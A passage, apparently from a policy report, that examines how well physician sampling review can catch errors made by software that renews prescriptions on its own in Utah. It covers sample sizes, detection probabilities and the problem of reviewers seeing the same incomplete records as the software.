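Across 20 classes, physicians would review 5,000 renewals, enough to find an error that affects 1 in 1,000 renewals in every class. But many drug errors occur in only one class. Reviewing 250 thyroid drug renewals, for example, could not reveal that the software renews ramipril despite high potassium.

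Reviewers keep looking for errors in a 10% sample after the software starts to act alone. If the software makes 10 serious errors in 10,000 renewals, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 65%. If reviewers recognise only a third of the errors they see, as in the Biro experiment, the chance of finding any falls to about 29%. Reviewers check prescriptions that the software has already sent, so patients will usually have their tablets by then.

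More reviews would not solve the problem of missing records. A physician who sees only the records the software had will approve the same ramipril renewal, and the review will count as agreement. To find such errors, Utah would have to check a sample of renewals against the patients' full records, or track patients afterwards for hospital admissions that a recent blood test could have prevented.
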